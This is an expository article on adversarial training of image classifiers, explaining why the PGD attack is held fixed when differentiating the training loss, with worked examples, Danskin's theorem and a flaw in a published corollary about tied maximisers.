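# Holding the attack fixed when differentiating the adversarial training loss

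## What does adversarial training differentiate, and what does it leave out?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Image classifiers given only ordinary training are easy to fool this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained one such network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It correctly labelled 95.2% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour pictures in ten classes, but only 3.5% when an attacker could shift each colour value by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

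Adversarial training is the usual defense against adversarial attacks. Before each update of the model, an attack searches for a damaging change to every input in the batch, and the update then uses the changed inputs in place of the originals. The attack follows the model's gradients, so the changes it finds depend on the model's parameters. The update ignores this dependence and treats the changed inputs as fixed data. The resulting gradient matches the one that full differentiation would give in some cases, but not in all.

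### The robust loss

Write x for an input, y for its correct label, θ for the parameters of the model and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A perturbation δ is the change that an attack makes to the input. It has to lie in an allowed set S, which for images is most often the set of all δ that move no coordinate by more than some bound ε. The robust loss is the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

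φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Adversarial training tries to find the θ that minimises the average of φ over the data. This is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, a form that Mądry and colleagues took from robust optimisation, where it goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The form is attractive because a small value of φ guarantees that every allowed perturbation does little harm, however it is computed.

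The model, the data and S completely determine the value of φ, so the definition doesn't involve an attack algorithm. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss as a function of δ has many separate peaks. Training instead uses whatever perturbation a search can find in a reasonable time.

### One training step

The search that Mądry and colleagues used is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Here it climbs the loss; the name comes from viewing this as descent on the negative loss.) It begins at a random point δ₀ in S and then repeats the following step K times:

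δₖ₊₁ = clip( δₖ + α · sign(∂L/∂δ at δₖ), −ε, ε )

The derivative in this formula is taken with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. The sign function replaces each coordinate of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by the same amount α regardless of the size of its gradient. Mądry and colleagues preferred signed steps because they make α simpler to choose. The projection is done by clipping, which moves any coordinate that has gone past the bound back to it. A single step of size ε from the unperturbed input gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation.

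They argue that one random start is enough each time training visits an image, because training passes over the data many times and each pass starts the attack from a new point.

After the K steps comes the update, with learning rate η:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ at (θ, x + δ_K, y)

With the attack held fixed, the update is the same one that ordinary training would make on the perturbed image. Mądry and colleagues describe it as "normally training the network on the perturbed input".

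For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" set ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and used 7 steps of size 2 during training. Seven steps can move a colour value by at most 14 levels, but its allowed range is 16 levels wide, so a value that starts at one end cannot reach the other. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the 7-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step version of the same attack. The 45.8% was a notable result in 2017, though the paper still described it as far from satisfactory. The gap of about four points between the two attacks shows that seven steps did not always find the worst perturbation.

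### The two terms of the derivative

Fix the random start. The whole search is then a function that takes θ and returns a perturbation, δ(θ). The loss at that perturbation is the attained loss,

A(θ) = L(θ, x + δ(θ), y)

and it is at most φ(θ), since the search can do no better than the true maximum. The parameters enter A in two places: once in the model that classifies the picture, and once more in the attack that altered the picture. Where A is differentiable, the chain rule gives one term for each:

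dA/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂L/∂δ

The first term is the partial gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ with the perturbation held fixed. The second is the response term. Its factor dδ/dθ describes how the perturbation would shift if the parameters changed slightly, and ∂L/∂δ describes how that shift would change the loss. The two terms sum to the total gradient, but standard adversarial training computes only the partial gradient and drops the response term.

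A toy loss with one parameter and a one-number perturbation is simple enough to work by hand:

L(θ, δ) = ½θ²(1 + δ)² − θ, with δ allowed between −0.3 and 0.3

Suppose the attack starts at δ = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.1, without the sign. The derivative of L in δ at the start is θ², so the attack returns δ(θ) = 0.1θ², which is 0.1 at θ = 1. The partial gradient in θ there is θ(1 + δ)² − 1 = 0.21. The response term is the product of ∂L/∂δ = 1.1 and dδ/dθ = 0.2, which is 0.22. The total derivative of the attained loss is therefore 0.21 + 0.22 = 0.43. The conventional update uses only the partial gradient, which is slightly less than half of this total.

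The omission doesn't always matter. If we narrow the allowed range to ±0.05 and repeat the calculation, the step overshoots the range and clipping returns 0.05 for every θ near 1. This makes dδ/dθ zero, so the gradient is 0.1025 whether or not the attack is held fixed.

Mądry and colleagues wrote that it was not clear in advance that the partial gradient gives a direction which lowers the robust loss. They used Danskin's theorem, a classical result on the derivatives of maxima, to argue that it does. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give the same justification, but concede that the theorem does not strictly apply because PGD only approximates the maximum. Their recipe is to solve the inner maximisation and "backpropagate through the solution". Their formula evaluates the gradient in θ at the perturbation that the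 search returned and does not differentiate the search, though the wording is easy to misread that way.

### Where the code cuts the dependence

Libraries for automatic differentiation record the operations that produce a number in a graph, and then run through the graph backwards to obtain derivatives. Any quantity whose history is missing from the graph counts as a constant. In the style of PyTorch, one such library, a training step looks like this:

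```
delta = uniform(-eps, eps)
repeat K times:
    loss  = L(theta, x + delta, y)
    g     = grad(loss, delta)          # returned without a graph of its own
    delta = clip(delta + alpha * sign(g), -eps, eps)
    delta = detach(delta)              # history erased

loss  = L(theta, x + delta, y)
theta = theta - eta * grad(loss, theta)    # the partial gradient
```

Two things stop gradients from flowing through the perturbation to θ, and either would be enough. By default, the library returns the input gradient g as bare numbers, with no record of how g was computed from θ, so a perturbation built from g has no recorded link to θ. Detaching then removes any history that remains. Programmers often detach routinely. For example, the PGD routine in Torchattacks, a PyTorch collection of ready-made attacks, detaches the images before the search begins and again after adding the random start.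 Code that passes the gradient to a separate numerical library and takes the step there also breaks the link, because the perturbation comes back as an array with no history.

So the convention is rarely visible as a decision. Someone who writes the loop in the most obvious way gets the partial gradient, and to get anything else they have to change two lines:

```
g     = grad(loss, delta, create_graph=True)
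delta = clip(delta + alpha * step(g), -eps, eps)    # and no detach
```

The option `create_graph` makes the library record the computation of the gradient so that it can differentiate the gradient too. This is necessary because the perturbation after one step contains ∂L/∂δ, and differentiating that with respect to θ produces the mixed second derivatives ∂²L/∂δ∂θ. Each later step starts from a perturbation that already depends on θ, so the dependence carries through. The function `step` must be smoother than the sign function, whose derivative is zero wherever it exists. With the sign function, the library would still record the graph, but the gradient passed back through it would be zero.

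Backward differentiation computes the product of ∂L/∂δ with the matrix dδ/dθ without writing out the matrix itself. For one CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, and a network with 316 million parameters, that matrix would have close to a trillion entries. Backward differentiation still has to keep the intermediate results of all K steps in memory until the update, and this memory use is one practical reason to leave the response term out.

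### What the strongest models do now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at the same bound of 8 out of 255. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts results from stronger attacks tailored to a particular model. In April 2026, the network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04% accuracy under attack. The network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ranked first, with 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. The second-place entry adds an operator to that trained network. It reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a tailored attack lowered this to 73.10%.

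The improvement of nearly thirty points does not seem to come from a different derivative. Bartoldson and colleagues start from the same min-max objective and run ten signed PGD steps of size 2/255 from a random start. Their training loss is TRADES, which balances performance on clean and perturbed inputs. Their work differs from the 2017 work mostly in scale, with the leading network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. They describe the ten-step attack as a modification of the training data, as is conventional, and say that an adversarial iteration takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

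A rough count that assumes no differentiation through the attack gives about the same factor. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of compute, and a backward pass takes one unit for the derivatives that lead back to the input and another for those with respect to the parameters. Ten attack steps then take 20 units and an update on both the clean and the perturbed batch takes 6, for a total of 26, compared with 3 for an ordinary iteration. Keeping the response term would add another backward pass through all ten steps, raising the factor well above nine.

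*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a higher figure of 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. This figure is self-reported and does not appear on the April 2026 leaderboard. They too trained with ten-step TRADES, and their gains came largely from using a larger model and training for longer. The smaller of their two models reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes over the data, and the larger reached 74.97% after 10,000.

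These results show that the partial gradient has been good enough for the top models, but not that it is the better choice. The leaderboard would also allow an alternative. RobustBench restricts how a defence classifies an image (it has to give usable input gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop) but sets no such condition on how the parameters were obtained. Current scores also have less room to improve than their distance from 100% suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that robust accuracy on this task levels off near 90%, and they estimate from a small study that people would do no better on the attacked images, because about a tenth of these no longer fit their original label. For those images, the allowed set S is too large, and a model with low robust loss would have to give an answer that a person would call wrong.

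### Which optimum?

One can ask whether dropping the response term changes the optimum, and get opposite answers depending on which function the optimum belongs to.

The robust loss φ depends on neither the attack nor the update rule, so the choice of derivative can affect whether training reaches its minimum but not where that minimum is. The attained loss does depend on the attack, so seven steps and twenty steps give different functions, in general with different minima. The total gradient is the derivative of the attained loss and is zero at its minimum, if the loss is smooth there. The partial gradient is zero at that minimum only if the response term is also zero, which it usually isn't, so training that follows the partial gradient will usually settle somewhere else.

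In the toy example, with the allowed range back at ±0.3, the robust loss has its minimum at θ ≈ 0.59, where the worst perturbation is always δ = 0.3. The attained loss has its minimum at θ ≈ 0.79, and training on the partial gradient settles at θ ≈ 0.87. Training on the total gradient ends closer to the robust optimum here, but only by coincidence. It reaches a lower θ than the partial gradient does because a smaller θ makes the attack take a smaller step, and a model on which the attack performs poorly does not necessarily resist perturbations.

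The two losses can differ greatly in real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained their large CIFAR-10 network against FGSM, the one-step attack. Its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM, as good as an ordinary network's on clean images, but 0.0% under PGD. They suggest that the network overfitted to the very restricted set of examples FGSM produces. The attained loss had fallen almost as far as it could while the robust loss stayed high, even though every update held the perturbation fixed. If the attack varies smoothly with θ, the response term pushes training further towards this outcome, because it moves the parameters towards values where the attack finds less damaging perturbations.

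## Why can the attack be held fixed when it is the exact maximiser?

In the toy example above, the attack stopped after one step, and the partial gradient was about half of the full derivative. If the attack had found the exact maximiser, the two would have been equal. When exactly one perturbation in S maximises the loss, the partial gradient at that perturbation is the gradient of the robust loss φ. This follows from a theorem that John Danskin published in a 1966 article and again in a 1967 book on max-min problems.

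### Danskin's theorem

Take a single training example and shorten L(θ, x + δ, y) to L(θ, δ), so that φ(θ) is the maximum of L(θ, δ) over δ in S. The theorem has three conditions:

- S is compact (for a perturbation made of finitely many numbers, this means closed and bounded) and is the same set for every θ.
- L is continuous, and for each fixed δ in S it is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∂L/∂θ is continuous in θ and δ jointly.

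Under these conditions φ has a slope in every direction h. The slope is one-sided, meaning that it describes what happens as θ moves towards h and not what happens as it moves away. Its value is

φ′(θ; h) = max over all maximisers δ* of hᵀ ∂L/∂θ(θ, δ*)

If there is only one maximiser, the maximum on the right has only one candidate. The slope is then linear in h, which makes φ differentiable, and

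∇φ(θ) = ∂L/∂θ at (θ, δ*)

The right-hand side is the partial gradient. Cevher (2023) states the theorem in this form in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at EPFL, and draws the same conclusion for adversarial training. Training minimises an average of φ over many examples, and the result still holds there. Each example has its own perturbation, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients.

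### Bounding the change from both sides

To prove this for a single maximiser, suppose the parameters move from θ to θ + h, and let δₕ be a maximiser at the new parameters.

The old worst perturbation δ* is still allowed after the move, so φ(θ + h) is at least L(θ + h, δ*). This gives a lower bound:

φ(θ + h) − φ(θ) ≥ L(θ + h, δ*) − L(θ, δ*)

The new worst perturbation δₕ was already allowed before the move, so φ(θ) is at least L(θ, δₕ). This gives an upper bound:

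φ(θ + h) − φ(θ) ≤ L(θ + h, δₕ) − L(θ, δₕ)

Each right-hand side is the change in loss between two parameter values at the same perturbation, so it involves only derivatives in θ. The lower bound equals hᵀ ∂L/∂θ(θ, δ*) plus an error that shrinks faster than h. By the mean value theorem, the upper bound equals hᵀ ∂L/∂θ(θ + th, δₕ) for some t between 0 and 1. The two bounds agree to first order if δₕ approaches δ* as h shrinks.

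As h → 0, δₕ converges to δ* because S is compact and δ* is the only maximiser at θ. Since S is compact, any sequence of δₕ with h → 0 has a subsequence that converges to some δ′ in S. Each δₕ gives at least as high a loss at θ + h as any other δ in S, and since L is continuous, δ′ does the same at θ. So δ′ is a maximiser at θ and must equal δ*. The continuity of ∂L/∂θ then makes the slope in the upper bound converge to the slope in the lower bound, which completes the proof.

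The proof doesn't differentiate L with respect to δ, so S could be a finite list of alterations. L doesn't have to be concave in δ, and it can have any number of peaks over S as long as one is higher than the rest. The maximiser has to be a continuous function of θ, but it doesn't have to be differentiable.

The requirement that S stay the same as θ changes is easier to overlook. Let L(θ, δ) = δ, with δ allowed between 0 and θ. The maximum is φ(θ) = θ, which has slope 1. But L does not contain θ, so its partial gradient is 0 and the entire derivative comes from the moving bound. This cannot happen with a fixed ε, but it could in a training scheme that made ε depend on the model's parameters.

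Compactness can be weakened. The proof uses it to show that maximisers at nearby parameters have a subsequence that converges to a maximiser at θ, and *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026), a paper on optimal transport, assumes this property directly. It also weakens uniqueness: if several perturbations tie for the maximum but all give the same gradient in θ, then φ is still differentiable and has that gradient. *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* (2026) proves the converse, that wherever φ is differentiable, every maximiser gives the same gradient. So φ is differentiable exactly when all the maximisers give the same gradient, and having a single maximiser is the simplest way to meet this condition. For example, if a model crops the border off each image before processing it, the border pixels don't affect the loss. There are then infinitely many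 maximisers, but the choice of border pixels doesn't affect the gradient.

### The same idea in economics

Economists call this result the envelope theorem. Suppose a firm sells q units at price p, has production costs c(q), and chooses q to maximise its profit pq − c(q). If the price rises by a cent, profit rises by q cents, to first order. The firm will also adjust its output, but the old output was the best choice at the old price, so a small adjustment adds almost nothing to profit. We can therefore compute the effect of the price on profit as if output were fixed.

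For each fixed δ, the loss as a function of θ is a curve, and φ is the upper envelope of these curves, which gives the envelope theorem its name. At any given θ, the envelope touches the curve for the perturbation that is worst there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the envelope theorem and Danskin's theorem as a single result and illustrates it with the maximum of θa − ½a² over a.

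The picture also suggests an even shorter proof, which *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) adapts from a 2002 article by the economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal. Suppose φ is differentiable at θ₀, and let δ* be a maximiser there. The difference φ(θ) − L(θ, δ*) is never negative, because φ is the maximum, and it is zero at θ₀. It therefore has a minimum at θ₀, so its gradient there is zero, and φ and L(·, δ*) have the same gradient at θ₀. This proof doesn't need S to be compact or the gradient to be continuous, but it assumes that φ is differentiable, which Danskin's conditions guarantee when there is a single maximiser.

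The reinforcement-learning paper applies the result to a case where the maximising variable is a whole network. It trains an encoder against an adversary network that predicts the encoder's next output. Each encoder update freezes the adversary's parameters but lets gradients pass through the adversary's input data, which depend directly on the encoder. The theorem permits ignoring only the dependence of the best adversary on the encoder. The paper notes that the gradient through the data is generally not zero, so cutting that path as well would give the wrong gradient.

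### Where the response term goes

The proofs above avoid the chain rule, so they don't show what happens to the response term. Suppose L is also differentiable in δ and the exact maximiser δ*(θ) is a differentiable function of θ. The chain rule then gives the same two terms as before, and the theorem implies that the second is zero.

If the model stays at θ but receives the worst perturbation for a model with parameters θ + tv, where v is some direction, its loss is L(θ, δ*(θ + tv)). This loss is largest at t = 0, because δ*(θ) is by definition the worst perturbation for the model at θ. Its derivative with respect to t is therefore zero at t = 0, and that derivative is the response term in the direction v.

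This happens in one of two ways. When the maximiser lies in the interior of S, ∂L/∂δ is zero there, so it makes no difference how fast the maximiser moves.

When the maximiser is on the boundary of S, ∂L/∂δ is usually not zero, because the loss would keep rising if the perturbation could go further. If the boundary is smooth at that point, as it is when S is a ball, the gradient points straight outwards, since otherwise the perturbation could increase the loss by moving along the boundary. A small change in θ leaves the maximiser on the boundary, so it can only move along the boundary, at right angles to the gradient. The product of the gradient and this movement is therefore zero.

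For the ball of radius ε, the gradient at δ* points outward, so ∂L/∂δ = c·δ* for some positive number c. The maximiser δ* stays on the boundary for all nearby θ, so δ*ᵀδ* = ε² there, and differentiating this with respect to θ gives δ*ᵀ(dδ*/dθ) = 0. Multiplying by c shows that the response term, (∂L/∂δ)ᵀ(dδ*/dθ), is zero.

The allowed set for CIFAR-10 is a box, and "at right angles to the boundary" has no clear meaning at its corners and edges, so we apply the argument to each colour value separately. At the maximiser, either the loss is flat in that colour value, or the value is at its limit and the loss would increase if it moved further out. In the second case, the loss would still increase in that direction after a small change in θ, so the value stays at its limit. In both cases, one of the two factors is zero.

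### An interior maximiser worked by hand

Let

L(θ, δ) = ½(θ − 1)² + θδ − ½δ², with δ between −2 and 2 and θ between 0 and 1

The derivative in δ is θ − δ, which is zero at δ* = θ. This is always well inside the allowed range. Substituting it gives the robust loss,

φ(θ) = ½(θ − 1)² + ½θ²

whose derivative is 2θ − 1 and whose minimum is at θ = 0.5. The partial gradient of L in θ is θ − 1 + δ, and at δ = θ this is also 2θ − 1. The maximiser moves as fast as θ does, so dδ*/dθ = 1, but the factor ∂L/∂δ = θ − δ* is zero. Training with either gradient takes the same steps and ends at 0.5.

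At θ = 0.8 the worst perturbation is 0.8 and the robust loss is 0.34. If θ moves to 0.9, the robust loss rises to 0.41. Keeping the perturbation at 0.8 gives a loss of 0.405, which is 0.005 too low because 0.8 is no longer the worst perturbation. If θ moves by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the error is 0.00005. A step one tenth as long makes the error a hundred times smaller, so the error disappears from the derivative.

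The attack has to run again after every update, because the theorem only lets us treat the perturbation as constant while computing one gradient. If δ stayed at 0.8 for the rest of training, the partial gradient would be θ − 0.2 and θ would settle at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Second, the equality holds only for first derivatives. The second derivative of φ is 2, but the second derivative of L in θ with δ fixed is 1. The remaining 1 comes from the maximiser moving as θ changes. An optimiser that uses curvature, such as Newton's method, would therefore get the wrong curvature if the attack were held fixed, even when the attack is the exact maximiser.

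### Two maximisers on the boundary

For the boundary case, consider a classifier with one weight w, which gives the input x the score wx and predicts the class +1 when the score is positive. Let x = 1, y = 1 and ε = 0.3. The margin is the label times the score, which is w(1 + δ) here, and any standard loss decreases as the margin grows. So for every w above 0, the worst perturbation is δ* = −0.3, which leaves a margin of 0.7w.

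With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)), the robust loss is log(1 + e^(−0.7w)), and its derivative at w = 1 is −0.232. Holding δ at −0.3 and differentiating log(1 + e^(−w(1 + δ))) in w gives the same number. The derivative in δ is −0.332, so the loss would rise if δ could go below −0.3. But the maximiser stays at −0.3 for every w near 1, so dδ*/dw is zero, and so is the response term. The two derivatives stop agreeing at w = 0, where the worst perturbation jumps from one end of the range to the other.

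In one dimension the boundary consists of two points, and a maximiser there has nowhere to slide. Two dimensions show the sliding. Let the classifier have weights w = (3, 4), so that the margin for a correct label of +1 is wᵀ(x + δ), and let δ be any vector of length at most 0.5. The worst perturbation points directly against the weights:

δ* = −0.5 · w/‖w‖ = (−0.3, −0.4)

When the first weight increases, w turns slightly and δ* turns with it, changing at the rate (−0.064, 0.048). The derivative of the margin in δ is w itself, (3, 4), which is far from zero. The response term for the margin is the dot product of these two vectors, 3 × (−0.064) + 4 × 0.048 = −0.192 + 0.192 = 0. It is zero because the perturbation only moves around the circle, and to first order this movement leaves the margin unchanged.

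### A penalty that guarantees a single maximiser

In these examples the maximiser was unique because the losses were simple. Neural networks come with no such assurance, but one can change the inner problem so that it has a single solution. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, did this by replacing the hard limit on the perturbation with a price for its size. With a squared-length price, their inner problem is

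maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²

where a larger γ makes large perturbations more expensive. The penalty curves downwards in every direction at the rate γ. If the loss is smooth enough in the input that it curves upwards at a rate of at most M, then for any γ above M the difference curves downwards everywhere, at the rate γ − M or more. Such a function is strongly concave. It has one peak, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

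The penalty doesn't contain θ, so the partial gradient of the whole expression with respect to θ is the ordinary loss gradient at the worst perturbation. Sinha and colleagues prove that this gradient equals the gradient of the penalised robust loss. Their inner problem doesn't bound δ, so the set of allowed perturbations isn't compact, and they use a variant of Danskin's theorem with a weaker condition.

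They also prove how fast things can change. Write B for the largest rate at which the input gradient of the loss changes with θ. The maximiser then moves by at most B/(γ − M) for each unit that θ moves. The gradient of the penalised robust loss changes at a rate of at most

A + BB′/(γ − M)

where A is the largest rate at which the loss gradient in θ changes with θ, and B′ the largest rate at which it changes with the input. The interior example above is a case of this. Its term −½δ² is a penalty with γ = 1, the rest of the loss is linear in δ so that M = 0, and A, B and B′ are all 1. The formulas give a speed of at most 1 for the maximiser and a curvature of at most 2 for the robust loss, and the example attains both.

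With these bounds, adversarial training has the same kind of convergence guarantee as ordinary training of a non-convex model. The average squared gradient of the objective falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates, down to a floor set by the accuracy of the inner search. The method took about as much computation as other adversarial training methods, which was 5 to 10 times as much as ordinary training.

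However, the proof covers only small to moderate amounts of robustness, because it needs a large γ, which keeps perturbations small. In tests on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against small perturbations but did worse against large ones, especially when the attack's limit applied to each pixel separately. The proof also does not extend to a penalty on the largest change to any single pixel, which is how the CIFAR-10 benchmark measures perturbation size, because such a penalty doesn't curve downwards in all directions.

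The choice of activation function also matters. The most common one, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero and no finite M bounds the curvature there. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives, such as the exponential linear unit. Building on earlier work by Katz and colleagues, they also show that finding the worst perturbation in a box for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

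### The argument for deep networks

Mądry and colleagues worked with ReLU networks and a hard limit on the perturbation, with no penalty. They justify holding the attack fixed with Danskin's theorem and experiments. They reduce the problem to one example, state the theorem and give the intuition that φ is locally the same function as the loss at the worst perturbation, so the two have the same gradient. This is slightly too strong. It is true of the one-weight classifier above, whose worst perturbation stays the same, but in the interior example the two functions touch only at θ and separate on either side, which is still enough for their gradients to be equal there.

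According to the paper's corollary to the theorem, the negative partial gradient at any maximiser is a descent direction for φ. This is true when there is only one maximiser, because the slope of φ in that direction is −‖∂L/∂θ‖², which is negative unless the gradient is zero. It can be false when several maximisers tie.

They concede three gaps between the theorem and their networks:

1. The loss is not continuously differentiable, because of the ReLUs and because of max-pooling, an operation that passes on only the largest of several values. Their answer is that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so that training will never land on one.
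2. PGD returns only an approximate maximiser. They offer no argument for this beyond the experiments.
3. PGD may converge to a local maximum instead of the global one. They reply that one can shrink S to a smaller region S′ in which the local maximum is the global one, and apply the theorem there. The update then lowers the worst loss within S′.

The third reply is correct for a single update, but S′ depends on where the search ended. The next update starts from different parameters and a different random point, so it may need a different S′. Updates that each lower the maximum over their own small region don't have to lower the maximum over all of S. Mądry and colleagues claim only that if the local maximum fools the network, the update reduces the loss at that adversarial example and so makes progress towards a robust model.

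The rest of the case is empirical. When Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, the loss on the perturbed training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they took this as a sign that they were solving the original min-max problem. This is weak evidence on its own, because they measured the loss the attack reached, which can fall without any gain in robustness, as it did when they trained against FGSM.

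Their study of the inner maximisation matters more. For five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed range and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This suggests that a single sufficiently long run of PGD reaches about as high a loss as any other. They acknowledge that isolated peaks with much higher loss could still exist where gradient-based search does not find them.

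Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, ran the PGD variant from AutoAttack for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The step at which it found its highest loss differed widely between images, and they concluded that the default step limit often stops the search too early. They justify the usual update by Danskin's theorem, but warn that a poor inner solution can make the update misleading.

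Another difficulty with the restart experiment is that it measures the heights of the peaks, while the theorem is about gradients in θ. Mądry and colleagues also compared the positions of the maxima. The distances between them were close to the distances between random points in the range, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line from one maximum to another. So these are separate peaks of almost equal height, and the experiment doesn't show that the partial gradient is the same at each of them. The similar heights are helpful when an attack has to stand in for the true maximum, but less so for uniqueness. When the highest peak is only slightly higher than the others, the theorem still holds at that θ, but a small update can be enough to make a different peak the highest.

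## What if several attacks are equally strong?

When several perturbations tie for the largest loss, each has its own gradient in θ, but the attack returns only one of the perturbations. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of the robust loss φ in a direction h is the largest inner product hᵀg over the gradients g at all the tied perturbations. A direction is therefore sure to lower φ only if it lowers the loss at every tied perturbation. If a step lowers the loss at one but raises it at another, the raised loss exceeds the old maximum and φ goes up.

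### The error in Corollary A.2

Mądry and colleagues missed this in their Corollary A.2, described above. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at any maximiser δ̄. They claim that −g is a descent direction for φ "as long as it is nonzero".

The proof applies Danskin's theorem in the direction +g. The maximum in the theorem runs over all maximisers, and δ̄ is one of them, so

φ′(θ; g) ≥ gᵀg = ‖g‖² > 0

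This is correct, and it shows that φ rises when the parameters move along +g. The proof then concludes that −g is a descent direction. For a differentiable function that would follow, because the slope backwards is minus the slope forwards. At a kink it doesn't follow, since a function can rise in both directions. To find the slope along −g, one has to apply the theorem a second time:

φ′(θ; −g) = max over all tied gradients g′ of −gᵀg′ ≥ −‖g‖²

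The inequality again holds because g is one of the candidates. But it only limits how fast φ can fall, and the corollary needs a guarantee that φ does fall. A small step along −g is guaranteed to lower φ if every tied gradient makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with g. If any tied gradient makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with g, the step raises φ.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. They stress that a descent step using the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the robust loss, however small the learning rate. Cevher, a co-author, now labels the corollary "proven wrong!" in his lecture course. The missing condition, that there is only one maximiser, is easy to overlook, and Maini and colleagues also omit it when they state the theorem.

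### Two ties worked by hand

Cevher's one-parameter example is L(θ, δ) = θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst δ has the same sign as θ, so φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient in θ is 1, and the corollary implies that lowering θ will lower φ. But φ is already at its minimum, so any step away from 0 raises it.

One might object that this does little damage, because no direction would have been better. With two parameters, a step can go wrong even where a good direction exists. Suppose that only two attacks are possible, with the losses

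L₁ = θ₁ + 2θ₂ and L₂ = θ₁ − 2θ₂

The robust loss is the larger of L₁ and L₂, which is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At the origin both losses are 0, and their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of size 0.1 against the gradient of L₁ leads to (−0.1, −0.2). This lowers L₁ to −0.5 but raises L₂ to 0.3, so the robust loss rises from 0 to 0.3. A step of any size η > 0 raises it by 3η.

Moving in the direction (−1, 0) lowers both losses at the same rate, and a step of 0.1 reduces the robust loss to −0.1.

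### Why a minimisation would have been easier

The same reasoning is valid when the inner problem is a minimisation. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), a study of attacks that tamper with inputs and attacks that tamper with models, considers the smallest loss that any allowed input can give, as a function of the model's parameters. Danskin's theorem then has a minimum in place of the maximum:

slope along h = min over all minimisers of hᵀg′

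Let h = −g, where g is the gradient at one of the minimisers. The list entry for that minimiser is −‖g‖², so the minimum of the list is at most −‖g‖². The slope is negative however many minimisers tie, so −g is a descent direction.

In the two-attack example, the smaller of the two losses is θ₁ − 2|θ₂|. The step from the origin to (−0.1, −0.2), which raised the maximum to 0.3, lowers this minimum to −0.5. A step lowers the minimum if it lowers any one of the tied losses, but it lowers the maximum only if it lowers all of them.

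### Near-ties and finite steps

Ties are harmful only when the tied attacks give different gradients, and parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing on such a tie. Under Danskin's conditions φ is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded near any θ. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, and wherever φ is differentiable, all the maximisers share one gradient.

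Training doesn't choose parameters at random, though. Minimising a maximum tends to lead towards kinks, because lowering the loss under the strongest attack reduces the maximum only until another attack gives an equally high loss. In the two-attack example, every update against the stronger attack moves θ₂ towards the kink at θ₂ = 0 or past it.

Near-ties also matter, because updates have a finite length. Suppose the parameters are (0, 0.01). The first attack is now the only maximiser, with a loss of 0.02 against −0.02 for the second, so (1, 2) is the true gradient of φ and its negative is a descent direction. But a step of size 0.1 raises the robust loss from 0.02 to 0.28. Only steps shorter than about 0.013 lower it.

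More generally, let g and g′ be the gradients at the strongest and second-strongest perturbations. To first order, a step of size η makes the second perturbation stronger than the first if the gap between their losses is less than η·gᵀ(g − g′). In the example, this product is 8η, so the gap of 0.04 closes at η = 0.005. A step size between 0.005 and 0.013 goes past the kink but still lowers the adversarial loss.

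Nobody seems to have published how often trained networks meet this condition. The restart experiment by Mądry and colleagues suggests that near-ties are common, but determining how many are harmful would require the gradients in θ at the different maxima.

### A descent direction from several attacks

Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which is based on the shortest vector p in the convex hull of the tied gradients. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of these gradients, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If p is not zero, a small enough step in the direction −p lowers the loss at every tied perturbation.

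To see why, suppose that gᵀp < ‖p‖² for some tied gradient g. Moving slightly from p towards g would then give a shorter vector that is still in the hull, which contradicts the choice of p. So gᵀp ≥ ‖p‖² for every tied gradient g, and the slope of φ along −p is at most −‖p‖².

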